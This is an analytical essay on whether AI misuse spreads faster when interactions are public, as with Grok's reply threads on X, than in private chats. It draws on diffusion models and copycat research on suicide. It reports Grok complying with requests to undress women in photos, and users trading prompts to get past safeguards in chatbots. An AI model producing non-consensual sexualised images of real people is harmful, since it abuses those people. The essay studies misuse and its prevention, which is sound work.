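# How AI misuse spreads when interactions are public and when they are private

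## Public and private AI surfaces, and what can spread between users

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to defraud someone or to make a sexual picture of a real person without their consent. Most people use AI in private chats, which at most the company running the system can read. A few systems answer publicly in social media threads, where anyone can read the request, the answer and the comments. People who see misuse may copy it, but they may also report it, and the company may then stop it sooner. So it isn't obvious whether public visibility makes misuse spread faster, further or to different people.

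A man who wants an AI system to edit a woman's photo so that she appears nearly undressed can ask in public or in private. To ask in public, he can reply to her photo on the social network X and tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, which posts its answer in the same thread. Anyone who opens the thread, including the woman, can learn that such a request is possible, how he worded it, which account he used, whether Grok complied, and whether other users cheered or objected. *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (Reuters, 2026) describes a musician in Rio de Janeiro who found requests of this kind in the notifications for her New Year's Eve photo. She assumed Grok would refuse, but it complied, and the pictures were soon circulating on X.

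The second time, he uploads the same photo to a private chat. He learns whether his wording works, and the provider may learn it too if it keeps records and checks them. The woman doesn't find out unless the picture surfaces, and nobody picks up his wording unless he shares it. A refusal would also show that the wording failed, but other users don't see it in a private chat.

### The range of surfaces

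An interaction surface is where a person uses an AI system. On a public surface, people other than the user can see the request, the output or both by default. On a private surface, only the user and possibly the provider can see them. Assistants inside social networks are mostly private. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) gives Meta AI on Instagram as an example and treats X as the structurally different case. The two labels are a bit crude because several arrangements fall between them, so the entries below list who can see what.

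| Surface | Request | Output | User's identity | Success or failure | Reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reply bot | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone sees the account name, which may be a pseudonym | Anyone, refusals included | Anyone |
| Public feed or gallery | Depends on the design | Anyone | Usually an account name | Mostly successes, since people rarely post failures | Anyone, if the feed allows comments or likes |
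| Shared link | Anyone with the link | Anyone with the link | Depends on the design | Whatever the sharer chose to share | Only where someone posts the link |
| Group chat | Members | Members | Members | Members | Members |
| Private chat | User, possibly provider | User, possibly provider | Provider, if the user has an account | User, possibly provider | None |
| Programming interface | Developer, possibly provider | Developer, possibly provider | Provider knows the developer, not always the end user | Developer, possibly provider | None |
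| Model on one's own machine | User | User | User | User | None |

A programming interface lets another company's software send requests to a model, so the person typing may never deal with the provider. A model that runs on a user's own machine is usually open-weight, meaning its developer has published the numbers that make it work. No provider stands between that user and the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that malicious users can bypass the safeguards of such models, and that tracing a picture back to its maker is especially hard.

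Shared links are the easiest public surface to overlook. Graphika's *Don't Look at This Photograph* describes people, probably paid marketers, who advertised "nudify" services (tools that undress people in photos) by creating publicly viewable chats on an AI platform. They filled the chats with keywords so that search engines would rank them highly.

Outsiders can collect a lot of data from a public reply bot without the company's help. *@GrokSet* (2026) is a research dataset of 182,707 public Grok threads from March to early October 2025, containing about 1.1 million posts. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) gathered about two million conversations in five weeks, after X had turned down their official request for data. The public record includes failed attempts as well as successful ones. According to Dawn's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot is facing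 widespread backlash on X*, Reuters once counted 102 public requests in ten minutes to put people into bikinis, a count that nobody outside the provider could make for private chats.

But "anyone can see it" is a long way from "many people saw it". In a sample of 169,137 Grok exchanges from March to May 2025, Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply got 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. Nearly 80% of the requests sat inside existing threads, where casual readers seldom look, and the researchers suggest that Grok may work more like a private resource than a public intervention. I'd be wary of

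 carrying that figure over to misuse, since most of the sample consisted of ordinary questions and fact-checks, and a sexualised picture of a famous person may travel quite differently. A median also hides the extremes. One reply with a million views outweighs twenty thousand replies with 44 views each.

### The idea, the technique and the output

Three things can pass from one user to another: the idea that something can be done, the technique for doing it, and the output. A misuse technique is a reusable way of getting an AI system to help with something harmful. It can be as simple as a plainly worded request.

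The idea of using an undressing app can spread through advertising alone. Fortune (2023) reported Graphika's count that 24 million people visited undressing websites in September 2023. The number of links advertising such apps on social media had grown by more than 2,400% since the start of that year. Someone who saw one of those links learned that these tools existed and where to find one, without needing to see another user's request or picture.

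People can repost AI outputs, such as altered pictures, to a large audience that doesn't know how to make them. In *'DignifAI:' 4chan Is Editing Pictures to Clothe Women*, 404 Media described altered images of women that spread from the forum 4chan to Twitter, where they drew more attention.

People who use AI tools privately can still share their techniques in public. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) relays a WIRED investigation into users of Google's and OpenAI's chatbots, some of whom traded prompts and methods in a Reddit thread that has since disappeared. The thread was a semi-public channel, meaning a forum, chat group or link collection where users of any tool show each other requests and results. Harmless use follows much the same pattern. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) describes most use of generative AI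 in the workplace as private and individual, yet users post prompts, partial transcripts and screenshots on forums.

A private AI surface limits what other users see by default, but users can still tell each other whatever they like. Exposure, meaning one person seeing another's misuse technique or its result, takes more effort when the tool is private. Someone has to publish the technique, and someone else has to find it, presumably by looking for it. In a public reply thread, people can see it when they came for something else. If public surfaces do draw in different people, this seems the most likely reason.

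### Four steps that became one

A non-consensual sexualised image is an AI-made or AI-edited sexual picture of a real person who did not agree to it. Fontana and colleagues break the older way of making and posting one into four steps:

1. Get a capable tool, typically a nudify app or website, or a specially adapted model.
2. Find a photo of the target and upload it.
3. Generate the picture in private.
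4. Distribute it separately, on some public channel.

Each step added effort or delay. Getting the tool took some skill or searching, the picture had to be hosted somewhere online, and the person had time to reconsider between making it and posting it.

A public reply bot removes most of this. The tool is built into the platform, and the photo is either already there or attached to the request. The bot answers with a public post, often directly under the target's own photo, so generating the picture also distributes it. Viewers see the idea, the technique and the output together, because the request appears right above the result.

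The evidence is harder to interpret because a public reply bot both adds onlookers and reduces effort, and either change could increase misuse by itself. When Reuters wrote that X had "lowered the barrier to entry", it was referring to effort. An equally convenient private tool might have produced much of the same abuse without onlookers. Comparing Grok's public replies with an obscure nudify website can't separate the effects of audience and effort, since the two services differ in both.

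### Jailbreaks, safeguards and patches

A safeguard is a measure that stops a system from producing or posting harmful output, such as a filter on requests or a classifier that checks a picture before it appears. Developers now layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). In tests, sophisticated attackers still got past them about half the time when given ten attempts.

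A jailbreak is an input written to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it in nearly the same way, as a prompting attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Some misuse doesn't require a jailbreak, because the system has no safeguard against the request and the user can simply ask. A bystander who sees such a request can copy it without needing a forum to explain it.

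A patch is a change by the provider that stops a known misuse technique from working. Digital Camera World reported that Grok began to refuse requests to undress women after an investigative report in May 2025 on its doing so publicly. At the end of the year, X added an image-editing tool, and a trend for bikini edits followed. The refusals had evidently not carried over to the new tool, or not well enough.

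Providers also have to learn of a misuse technique before they can patch against it. They can see a technique posted on a public surface as soon as everyone else does, but users in a closed chat group may have it for weeks before the provider finds out. Developers of an open-weight model may be unable to patch it once the weights are public, which is why *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) favours staged release, in which developers watch how people use a model and patch it before publishing the weights.

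### Misuse seen and misuse that occurred

The question is whether seeing others misuse an AI system leads more people to misuse it, leads them to start sooner, or changes who misuses it, when the tool, its ease of use and its safeguards stay the same. Answering it requires an estimate of what would have happened if the same exchanges had been private.

Counts of misuse are much easier to come by than such estimates. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that raw incident counts mix up how much people use a system, how often a use does harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report it. Roughly:

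misuse seen = number of uses × share of uses that are misuse × chance that someone notices and records a case

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a public and a private surface each handle a million image requests, and that 3% of the requests on each, or 30,000, are abusive. If outsiders record one in ten of the abusive requests on the public surface and one in a thousand on the private one, they will count 3,000 cases on the public surface and 30 on the private one. Abuse will appear to be a hundred times more common on the public surface, even though the actual rate is the same on both.

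The same researchers describe the path into an incident database as a funnel. Someone must detect the harm and recognise AI as the cause. A record must survive and reach a person who reports it, and the database must then find the report and judge it within scope. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral passes these steps easily. Private misuse often goes undetected or is not traced to AI, and victims may keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) similarly notes that hidden AI use at school or work may be common but hardly appear in the databases.

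A worked example from Mengesha and colleagues shows how badly a count can mislead. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The harm count was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Most of the jump seems to come from a few composite entries, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. These are harms in private chats rather than deliberate misuse, but counts of misuse can mislead in the same way. Company figures also depend on how hard the company looks, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out.

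Public posts can also understate misuse. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in 53% of a sample of Grok's public images from late December 2025 (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026). By mid-January the share was below 10%, according to the group's follow-up, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), but Grok's separate website and app could still produce far more explicit pictures. Someone reading only the public threads would have thought the problem was mostly fixed, and couldn't have known how many users, if any, had moved to the private surfaces.

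Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals as long as the biases in reporting stay stable. This makes trends useful for a surface that stays public or stays private throughout, but much less useful when a company moves an AI system from a private window into a public thread, because the move itself changes how much misuse outsiders can see.

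## What theories of diffusion predict

Diffusion is the spread of something new through a population. Researchers have mostly studied the diffusion of seeds, medicines and household appliances, but a misuse technique spreads in a similar way. Someone hears of it, may try it, and may pass it on. Most theories imply that a technique will spread faster on a public surface. It is less clear whether it will also reach more people in the end, because the standard models leave out the provider, who can also see a public technique and patch it.

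### Rogers's five attributes

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (2003) lists five attributes that help explain why some innovations catch on within a few years and others take decades. Adoption depends on how potential adopters perceive these attributes, which may differ from how an expert would rate them.

| Attribute | Meaning | For a misuse technique |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | How much better it seems than what it replaces | One line to a chatbot, against an evening with photo-editing software |
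| Compatibility | How well it fits people's values, experience and needs | Poor for most people, good for a minority |
| Complexity | How hard it seems to understand and use | Low for a plain request, higher for an elaborate jailbreak |
| Trialability | Whether people can try it on a small scale first | High, since a trial is one message |
| Observability | How easily others can see its results | High in a public thread, close to zero in a private chat |

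Making AI interactions public most directly changes how observable a misuse technique is. But Rogers considers two other attributes, relative advantage and compatibility, particularly important, so observability may not be the main influence on how fast a technique spreads.

One of his cases shows how little a visible example can do. A health worker spent two years urging the 200 families of a Peruvian village to boil their drinking water, and persuaded eleven. Fifteen housewives were already boiling theirs, but by local custom only the sick drank boiled water, and the other women saw the few who adopted it as sickly or as outsiders. Likewise, someone who finds it repugnant to use AI to undress a stranger in a photo probably won't start because he has seen others do it many times. If visibility matters, it should matter mostly for people who were already half willing.

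Trialability is high on both public and private surfaces, but a failed trial has worse consequences in public. Rogers cites a 1943 study of Iowa farmers, all of whom planted hybrid corn on part of their land before planting it on the rest. A private user can test a technique just as cautiously, and loses only a few seconds if the AI refuses. On a public surface, the refusal appears under the user's account name, next to a request he may not want his colleagues to read. Everyone else in the thread sees the result without taking that risk.

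Rogers illustrates observability with solar water heaters. In California he found three or four adopters on the same block, while many other blocks had none, and he took this as evidence that people copy what they can see. He also expects innovations that consist only of ideas to spread more slowly, because their use is hard to observe. A technique used in a private chat is an extreme case, since it is only text on one person's screen.

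Adopters also change what they adopt, which Rogers calls re-invention, and he reports that innovations spread faster when users can adapt them. Farmers could do little to adapt hybrid corn, because its advantage lasted for only one generation of seed. But anyone who sees a working chatbot request in a public thread can reword it within a minute, and a patch against the original may not cover the new version.

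### The Bass model

Rogers distinguishes between mass media, which are quick at telling people that something exists, and personal contact, which is better at persuading them to take it up. The marketing scholar Frank Bass built a similar distinction into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), and tested it on sales of eleven products. In its usual modern form it reads:

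dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of all eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, dF/dt is how fast that share grows, and 1 − F is the share who haven't adopted yet. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people adopt without influence from earlier adopters, because they thought of it themselves or read about it in the news. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly earlier adopters draw in others. Since q is multiplied by F, imitation has no effect at the start, and its influence grows as adopters accumulate.

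Suppose p is 0.001 per day and q is 0.5. At the start, a potential user adopts at a rate of 0.1% per day. Once a tenth of the group has adopted, the rate is 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 5.1% per day. If q were 0.05, the rate at that point would be 0.6%. *The Bass Model*, a technical note on forecasting by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, explains that when q is larger than p, new adoptions per day rise to a peak and then fall. When p is larger, they decline from launch onward.

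A public surface should mainly raise q, because each adopter is visible to more people. It may also raise p, because journalists can write about public threads more easily than about private chats. On a private surface, q is lower but not zero, because people still tell their friends and post screenshots in semi-public channels.

Lilien and colleagues list the basic model's assumptions, and several fit misuse badly. The model assumes that everyone in the target group eventually adopts, that everyone can come into contact with everyone else, that the strength of imitation never changes, and that earlier adopters only encourage others. In a real thread, some replies express disgust, which may put people off.

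### Thresholds and crowds

The Bass equation also treats all potential adopters as alike. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, instead assumed that people differ in their thresholds, meaning the number or share of others who must act before they do. His main example is a riot, where joining becomes safer as the crowd grows because the police are less likely to arrest any one person. Joining in abuse in a public thread may also become safer as more accounts take part, since a platform can easily ban one account but may struggle to ban ten thousand.

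Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. The next has a threshold of 1 and will join once one other person is rioting, and so on up to a threshold of 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. The two crowds differ by only one person, yet newspapers would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

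The result also holds when thresholds are less evenly spaced. Granovetter tried a normal distribution with an average threshold of 25. As he widened the distribution, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2, although the average threshold hadn't changed.

His calculation for random crowds applies most directly to public threads. Take a large city where exactly 1% of people have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and draw crowds of 100 at random. About 37% of these crowds contain nobody who will start a riot. Another 14% contain one starter and nobody willing to be second. So about half the crowds have at most one rioter, while some of the others riot on a large scale, although they all come from the same population. Responses to two photos on the same platform could differ as much, just because different people happened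 to open the threads. A researcher who collects only the threads where the behaviour spread widely will overestimate how contagious it is.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that the outcome depends less on the exact mix of thresholds if people sometimes act at random, presumably because someone who joins on a whim can fill a gap like the missing threshold of 1. Real crowds are surely somewhat random, so the contrast between 100 rioters and one is probably too stark.

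Threshold models also suggest that privacy has two opposing effects on who takes part. People in a private chat can't see how many others are acting. If thresholds were fixed, only people with a threshold of 0 and those who had seen enough examples elsewhere would act there, while a public surface would add people who would never have gone first. But privacy can also lower thresholds by making it less risky to act. A man who would need to see fifty others make a request before he made it under his own account name may not need to see anyone do so before he uses a private app. The theory gives no reason to think that one of these effects is always larger than the other.

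### Learning a technique and using it

*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of spread. In a simple contagion, contact with one source is enough. For example, someone can repeat a football score after hearing it from one friend. In a complex contagion, a person needs exposure from two or more people before adopting a behaviour. Centola and Macy expect this when the behaviour takes a lot of money or effort, or is risky or controversial.

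A complex contagion requires exposure to more than one source, so repeated exposure to the same source is not enough. One account that posts twenty altered pictures provides twenty exposures but only one source. By contrast, if a single contact passes on a cold with probability P, then E contacts pass it on with probability 1 − (1 − P)^E, even if they are all with the same person.

Centola and Macy suggest four reasons why people might need several sources:

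- The act may become cheaper or more worthwhile as others join.
- A surprising claim becomes more believable when different people confirm it.
- People may regard an act as more legitimate once several of their friends have done it.
- Excitement can build up in a group.

Each of these could operate in a thread full of similar requests. The second is probably the weakest there, because readers can already see from the output that the technique works.

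Learning a misuse technique is probably a simple contagion, because a person can learn all they need from one post or screenshot. Doing something shameful in public looks more like a complex contagion, since a person may first want to see several others do it and get away with it. In private, they have less need of others' approval. Many people may therefore learn a technique from a public thread and then use it only in private, where outsiders can't count them. Anyone comparing public with private misuse would then record as private some of the misuse that the public thread had caused.

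The two kinds of contagion also spread differently through a network. In a ring where each person is tied to the two nearest people on either side, one extra tie across the ring lets news jump to the far side, which is why sociologists have long stressed the value of distant acquaintances. But if each person needs two sources before adopting a behaviour, one tie is not enough, because the person at its far end has heard from only one adopter. The behaviour can jump only if three ties connect the same two neighbourhoods. The first person on the far side adopts after hearing from adopters through two of the ties, and the next adopts after hearing from one adopter through the third tie and from the first person. Centola and Macy call such a connection a wide bridge. In their simulations, randomly rewiring too many local ties stopped complex contagions altogether.

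On this view, a misuse technique could become widely known on a social network while its open use stayed within clusters of people who follow one another. But social media may weaken this limit on its spread. Centola's later chapter, *Complex contagions* (2022), describes "virtual" wide bridges on sites such as Facebook, where large networks of peers reinforce one another over long distances. A thread in which thirty accounts make the same kind of request might have a similar effect on a reader who knows none of them.

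In some of Centola and Macy's models, a person responds to the share of their contacts who have adopted a behaviour, so each contact who abstains makes that person less likely to adopt it. Most abstainers are invisible in a public thread because people who scroll past leave no trace. A reader may therefore think the behaviour is more common than it is, unless enough people object.

*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) contradicts the argument about networks. It finds that distant ties speed up the spread even of behaviour that people usually adopt only after seeing it from several sources, provided they sometimes adopt it sooner. This finding doesn't affect the distinction between knowing and doing, but it makes the prediction that public misuse will stay within clusters much less certain.

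### Fast and patched, or slow and unnoticed

None of these models includes anyone trying to stop the spread. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (2020) presents a more general model that reduces to the Bass model when nobody drops out. *Bass-SIR model for diffusion of new products* (2016) comes closer to describing a technique that can die out, because adopters can "recover" and stop influencing others. But they recover individually, whereas a patch stops everyone at once. When the patch arrives also depends on the spread, since a provider is more likely to notice a technique that thousands of people are using in the open.

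A worked example shows how much this can matter. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Two techniques each have 100,000 potential users and the same p of 0.001 per day. The first is on a public surface, where q is 0.5 per day, and the second on a private surface, where q is 0.05. If nobody has adopted at the start, the Bass equation has this solution:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

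For the public technique on day 10, (p + q)t is 0.501 × 10 = 5.01, and e^(−5.01) is about 0.00667. So:

F(10) = (1 − 0.00667) / (1 + 500 × 0.00667) = 0.9933 / 4.335 ≈ 0.229

That makes about 22,900 people. For the private technique, (p + q)t is 0.51, and e^(−0.51) is about 0.6005:

F(10) = (1 − 0.6005) / (1 + 50 × 0.6005) = 0.3995 / 31.02 ≈ 0.0129

That makes about 1,300 people, so after ten days the public technique has nearly eighteen times as many adopters. Without a patch, it would reach about 97,800 people by day 20.

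Suppose the provider patches the public technique on day 10 but doesn't find the private one. The public total stays at 22,900. The private total is about 6,600 on day 30, passes the public total around day 55, and reaches about 65,700 on day 90. If the provider patches the private technique before day 55, the public total remains higher.

The result depends heavily on the inputs, as changing one at a time shows:

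| Change | Public adopters when the patch arrives | Day the private technique overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22,900 | 55 |
| Public patch on day 5 | 2,200 | 15 |
| Public patch on day 15 | 78,500 | 103 |
| Public q of 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 3,100 | 19 |
| Private p of 0.0001 instead of 0.001 | 22,900 | 100 |

The total depends heavily on the date of the patch, because the public technique spreads fastest around day 12. A provider that patches in five days instead of fifteen cuts the total by a factor of more than thirty. Researchers who study the disclosure of software flaws have data on how quickly patches follow publicity, which would be a better basis for choosing the patch date than a guess.

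The tenfold gap in q is the other big assumption. Fitted values of q for ordinary consumer products average about 0.38 per year, so a value of 0.5 per day means imitation hundreds of times faster. That speed is conceivable for something a person can copy in seconds, but it could easily be too high. The equal values of p are also doubtful. If fewer people think of the technique by themselves when they can't see it in use, the private technique takes nearly twice as long to overtake the public one.

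Three further assumptions don't appear in the table. The first is that every potential user eventually adopts the technique, which can't be right for something most people find repugnant. The second is that the patch works completely, but users may reword the technique and keep using it. The third is that the private technique goes unnoticed for almost two months, but someone may report it before then, or the provider may find it in its own records.

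The example also counts people, but the amount of use may matter more. Suppose each adopter uses the technique once a day for as long as it works. The public technique then produces about 50,000 uses before it is patched on day 10. The private technique passes that total around day 25, a month earlier than it overtakes the public one in number of adopters, and reaches nearly two million uses by day 90. So if adopters keep using it, a private technique that works for months can do far more damage than a public one that is patched after ten days.

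### When similar behaviour looks like copying

To apply these theories to a real platform, researchers would have to measure imitation, which is hard to do from ordinary records of who did what. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with the old question of whether a boy would jump off a bridge because his friend did. The friend might have inspired him. The two might be friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they met through a love of roller coasters, which comes from the same taste for thrills. Or the bridge might be collapsing, so that jumping is the sensible choice for both.

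Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form ties. Suppose a man posts a sexualised edit on X on Monday, and one of his male followers posts one on Tuesday. The follower may have copied him. But he may also follow him because they share a taste that neither has mentioned in public. In that case, Monday's post still helps a researcher predict Tuesday's, even if the follower never saw it.

Shalizi and Thomas proved that observational data can't, in general, separate these two explanations when the shared trait is unrecorded. Knowing what both men did earlier doesn't solve the problem, and neither does adding a third person. Researchers have to measure the relevant traits or make strong assumptions about how the process works. Hiding Monday's post would probably have prevented Tuesday's if the follower copied it, but otherwise would not have helped the second victim.

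Shalizi and Thomas also tested a popular way around the problem. When one person names another as a friend and the other doesn't name them back, influence should run mainly from the named person to the one who named them. Some researchers had therefore treated a difference between the two directions as a sign of real influence. But when Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on each other, the difference still appeared in the expected direction in about 77% of 5,000 runs.

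The error can also go the other way. In a second simulation, people started with random choices and then mostly copied their contacts, who tended to be of the same social type. After a few hundred steps, type predicted choice, although it had no effect on choice. The association even changed sign within a single run. So if users of a public surface differ from private users, some of the difference may come from copying within groups that were already separate, rather than from the surface attracting a different kind of person.

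The same doubt applies to Rogers's example of solar heaters. Neighbours may copy each other, but they may also have similar incomes and houses, or visits from the same salesman. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls the last of these environmental confounding, where people with ties to each other share surroundings that affect them both. Many users of a social network share surroundings in this sense, because the company can change the product for all of them on the same day.

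The cleanest remedy is to decide at random who sees what, as experimenters on social influence do. Evidence from ordinary use has to exclude the rival explanations separately, and for AI misuse four of them come up again and again:

- A new feature, such as Grok's image-editing tool, can produce a sudden rise among people who never saw anyone else use it. A useful comparison would be a similar launch on a private surface.
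- Free access brings in people who were willing all along but wouldn't pay. In the Bass model this enlarges the group of potential users, and q can stay the same.
- Weak safeguards turn more attempts into outputs. A count of pictures may then rise while the number of people trying stays flat, so researchers need to count refused requests as well.
- A celebrity's endorsement is the hardest to separate, because seeing a famous person do something is itself an exposure. But it reaches everyone from one source, much as an advertisement does, and so belongs mostly in p. It can cause a jump in misuse without any spread from one ordinary user to the next. Evidence of that further spread would have to come from users who saw other people's requests and not the celebrity's.

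## Copycat studies of suicide, mass shootings and car theft

A copycat effect occurs when an act becomes more common because people saw or heard about an earlier one. Researchers have studied it most closely where officials or insurers keep dated records, as they do for suicides, killings and stolen cars. From these records, researchers can tell whether an act became more common after publicity, but rarely whether the people who acted had seen any of it. All three acts also take far more effort and risk to attempt than a request to a chatbot. The studies are therefore a better guide to whether people imitate what they see than to how much imitation to expect among AI users.

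### Suicides after front-page stories

Phillips (1974), in *The influence of suggestion on suicide*, examined suicides reported on the front page of the New York Times between 1947 and 1967 and found that national suicides rose afterwards. He named this rise the Werther effect, after Goethe's 1774 novel, which several authorities banned for fear that readers would imitate its hero's suicide.

One of the stories concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader who died at the start of November 1965. The United States recorded 1,710 suicides that month. To estimate how many there would have been without the story, Phillips averaged the Novembers on either side:

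(1,639 + 1,665) / 2 = 1,652

That leaves an excess of 58 suicides. Comparing November with November removes seasonal swings, and using both the year before and the year after removes any steady trend. When a story appeared after the 23rd of a month, Phillips looked at the following month instead.

Suicides exceeded the estimate after 26 of 33 stories, which would happen by chance about seven times in 10,000. The excess averaged about 58 deaths per story over the month of the story and the month after.

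Phillips then checked whether the pattern of deaths fitted imitation. Suicides didn't rise in the month before a story. When a story appeared in the first half of a month, 98% of the two-month excess in suicides fell in that same month, compared with 47% for later stories. Suicides also rose more after stories that got more publicity. The average excess was about 25 suicides for stories that the New York Daily News kept off its front page, and 83 for those it ran there for three days. The one story that stayed there for four days, the death of Marilyn Monroe, was followed by 198 excess suicides. The rise also depended on where a story was publicized. British suicides rose by an average of 13.5% after the two stories that London's Daily Mirror put on its front page, and fell slightly after the American stories that it kept off.

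These checks make a hidden common cause less likely but don't exclude one. *Imitation and Suicide* (1984) extended the data to 1977 and found the rise again, but suggested that the business cycle might explain it, since prominent people may also kill themselves more often in a downturn. Averaging the years on either side wouldn't remove the effect of a recession that lasted only one year. Phillips also reported that suicides in television soap operas led to real ones, but Kessler (1984) showed that he had misdated eight of the 13 fictional events, and found no link in corrected daily data.

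Publicity might also only hasten suicides that would have happened anyway, as the sociologist Émile Durkheim had argued. In that case, a fall of similar size should follow each rise. Phillips found no such fall in the next few months, but he couldn't rule out that some suicides had happened years early. Hastening AI misuse can matter even if the person would have discovered the technique alone a month later, because the provider might have patched it by then.

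### Publicity for the method

By 2019 there were enough studies of suicide reporting in the media to pool their results. In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020) found 31 studies that met their criteria and based their main estimates on the 20 with the lower risk of bias.

| Publicity | Outcome | Pooled change | 95% interval | Studies |
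|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a celebrity by suicide | All suicides | +13% | +8% to +18% | 14 |
| Same, with the method reported | Suicides by that method | +30% | +18% to +44% | 11 |
| One more article on suicide of any kind | All suicides | +0.2% | −0.3% to +0.8% | 5 |

The 30% rise in suicides by the reported method is the closest parallel to what might happen when someone publishes a misuse technique. But it doesn't isolate the effect of publishing the method, because the studies didn't compare stories that named the method with similar ones that didn't. Some of the rise may also have come from people switching methods. Switching alone would leave the total number of suicides unchanged, though, so the 13% rise in all suicides suggests that publicity does more than change which method people use.

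Switching may well happen with AI misuse too. A public thread of sexualised edits could attract people who already made such pictures with private apps. Public abuse would then rise without any increase in the number of abusers.

The near-zero result for general reporting suggests that exposure to the subject alone isn't enough to raise suicides. However, those studies mixed stories of every kind, including hopeful ones, and usually tracked suicides for only a day or so. Reports of entertainers' suicides had a larger effect (17%) than reports of suicides by politicians and other public figures (8%), perhaps because more people identify with entertainers.

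Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the estimates. Before-and-after designs can't establish cause. Results varied widely between studies, and the celebrity studies showed signs that researchers had left null results unpublished, so the 13% estimate may be too high. The studies of specific methods showed no clear sign of unpublished null results. An earlier, less strict review found an apparent Werther effect in only 36% of the findings it collected.

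The review's most important limit for AI is that it deliberately left out studies of newly emerging methods, meaning those that accounted for under 5% of suicides before the coverage began. The 30% figure therefore concerns methods that most adults presumably already knew about, so the coverage probably reminded people of a method more than it taught them one. A new jailbreak is more like an emerging method, since hardly anyone knows it until someone publishes it. Its use could grow by a much larger percentage, if only because it starts from almost nothing.

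Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, used daily records from South Korea for 2005 to 2018 and found that suicides rose by 16.4% within a day of the reports. Such a sudden rise is hard to explain by a recession. People responded more strongly to celebrities of their own gender, and they also copied the methods.

*Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* fits a model to deaths and helpline calls around two celebrity suicides to try to separate thinking about suicide from acting on it. After the actor Robin Williams died in 2014, there was an estimated tripling in the rate at which his death led people already considering suicide to act, and a more than thousandfold rise in the rate at which it led others to start considering it. Both figures depend on the model, since nobody observed these people directly. But they suggest that the thought spread much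 more widely than the act, which fits the distinction between learning a misuse technique and using it.

### Reporting guidelines and stories of coping

If publicity causes imitation, less publicity should reduce imitation. The best-known test took place in Vienna, where subway suicides rose sharply between 1984 and mid-1987. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) describes how a working group of the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines for journalists and reached an agreement with the media to stop reporting these cases. Subway suicides fell by 75% in the second half of 1987 and stayed low for five years.

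A fall that large and lasting is unlikely to be due to chance. But this was one city without a comparison group, and the guidelines were introduced at a peak, when some decline was likely anyway. It is also unclear whether some people died in other ways instead. Sonneck's *Subway-Suicide in Vienna (1980-1990)*, which surveyed the two largest Austrian newspapers, concluded that any influence of media reports was substantial only for particular methods. If that holds for AI, hiding a technique from public view might reduce its use without much reducing the wish to cause harm.

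Guidelines have since spread to many countries. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, a systematic review with searches up to November 2025, covers 15 studies from 11 countries. After the guidelines came out, articles were about a third more likely to leave out the method and 56% more likely to give accurate information about suicide and its prevention. Only three of the 15 studies measured suicides, so there is much better evidence that guidelines change what journalists write than that they prevent deaths.

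Some publicity may even help prevent suicide. In *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues named this possible effect after Papageno, a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who plans to kill himself until three boys remind him that he has another option. MedUni Vienna (2010) announced their work as the first proof that such an effect can occur. According to *When severe violence becomes a script* (2026), which calls suicide the best-established case of imitation, suicides tend to rise after reports that describe a method and fall after reports of people coping with a crisis.

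Newspapers don't choose their stories at random, so the pattern could partly reflect when and where they print hopeful ones. Randomised trials avoid this problem, and researchers can run them because giving someone a story of recovery raises fewer objections than giving them a harmful one. But trials have to use a milder outcome than death. In *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients*, Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues (2021) assigned 172 patients to read either a story of recovery or an unrelated article. They measured suicidal thoughts, because 172 patients are far too few to detect a difference in suicides.

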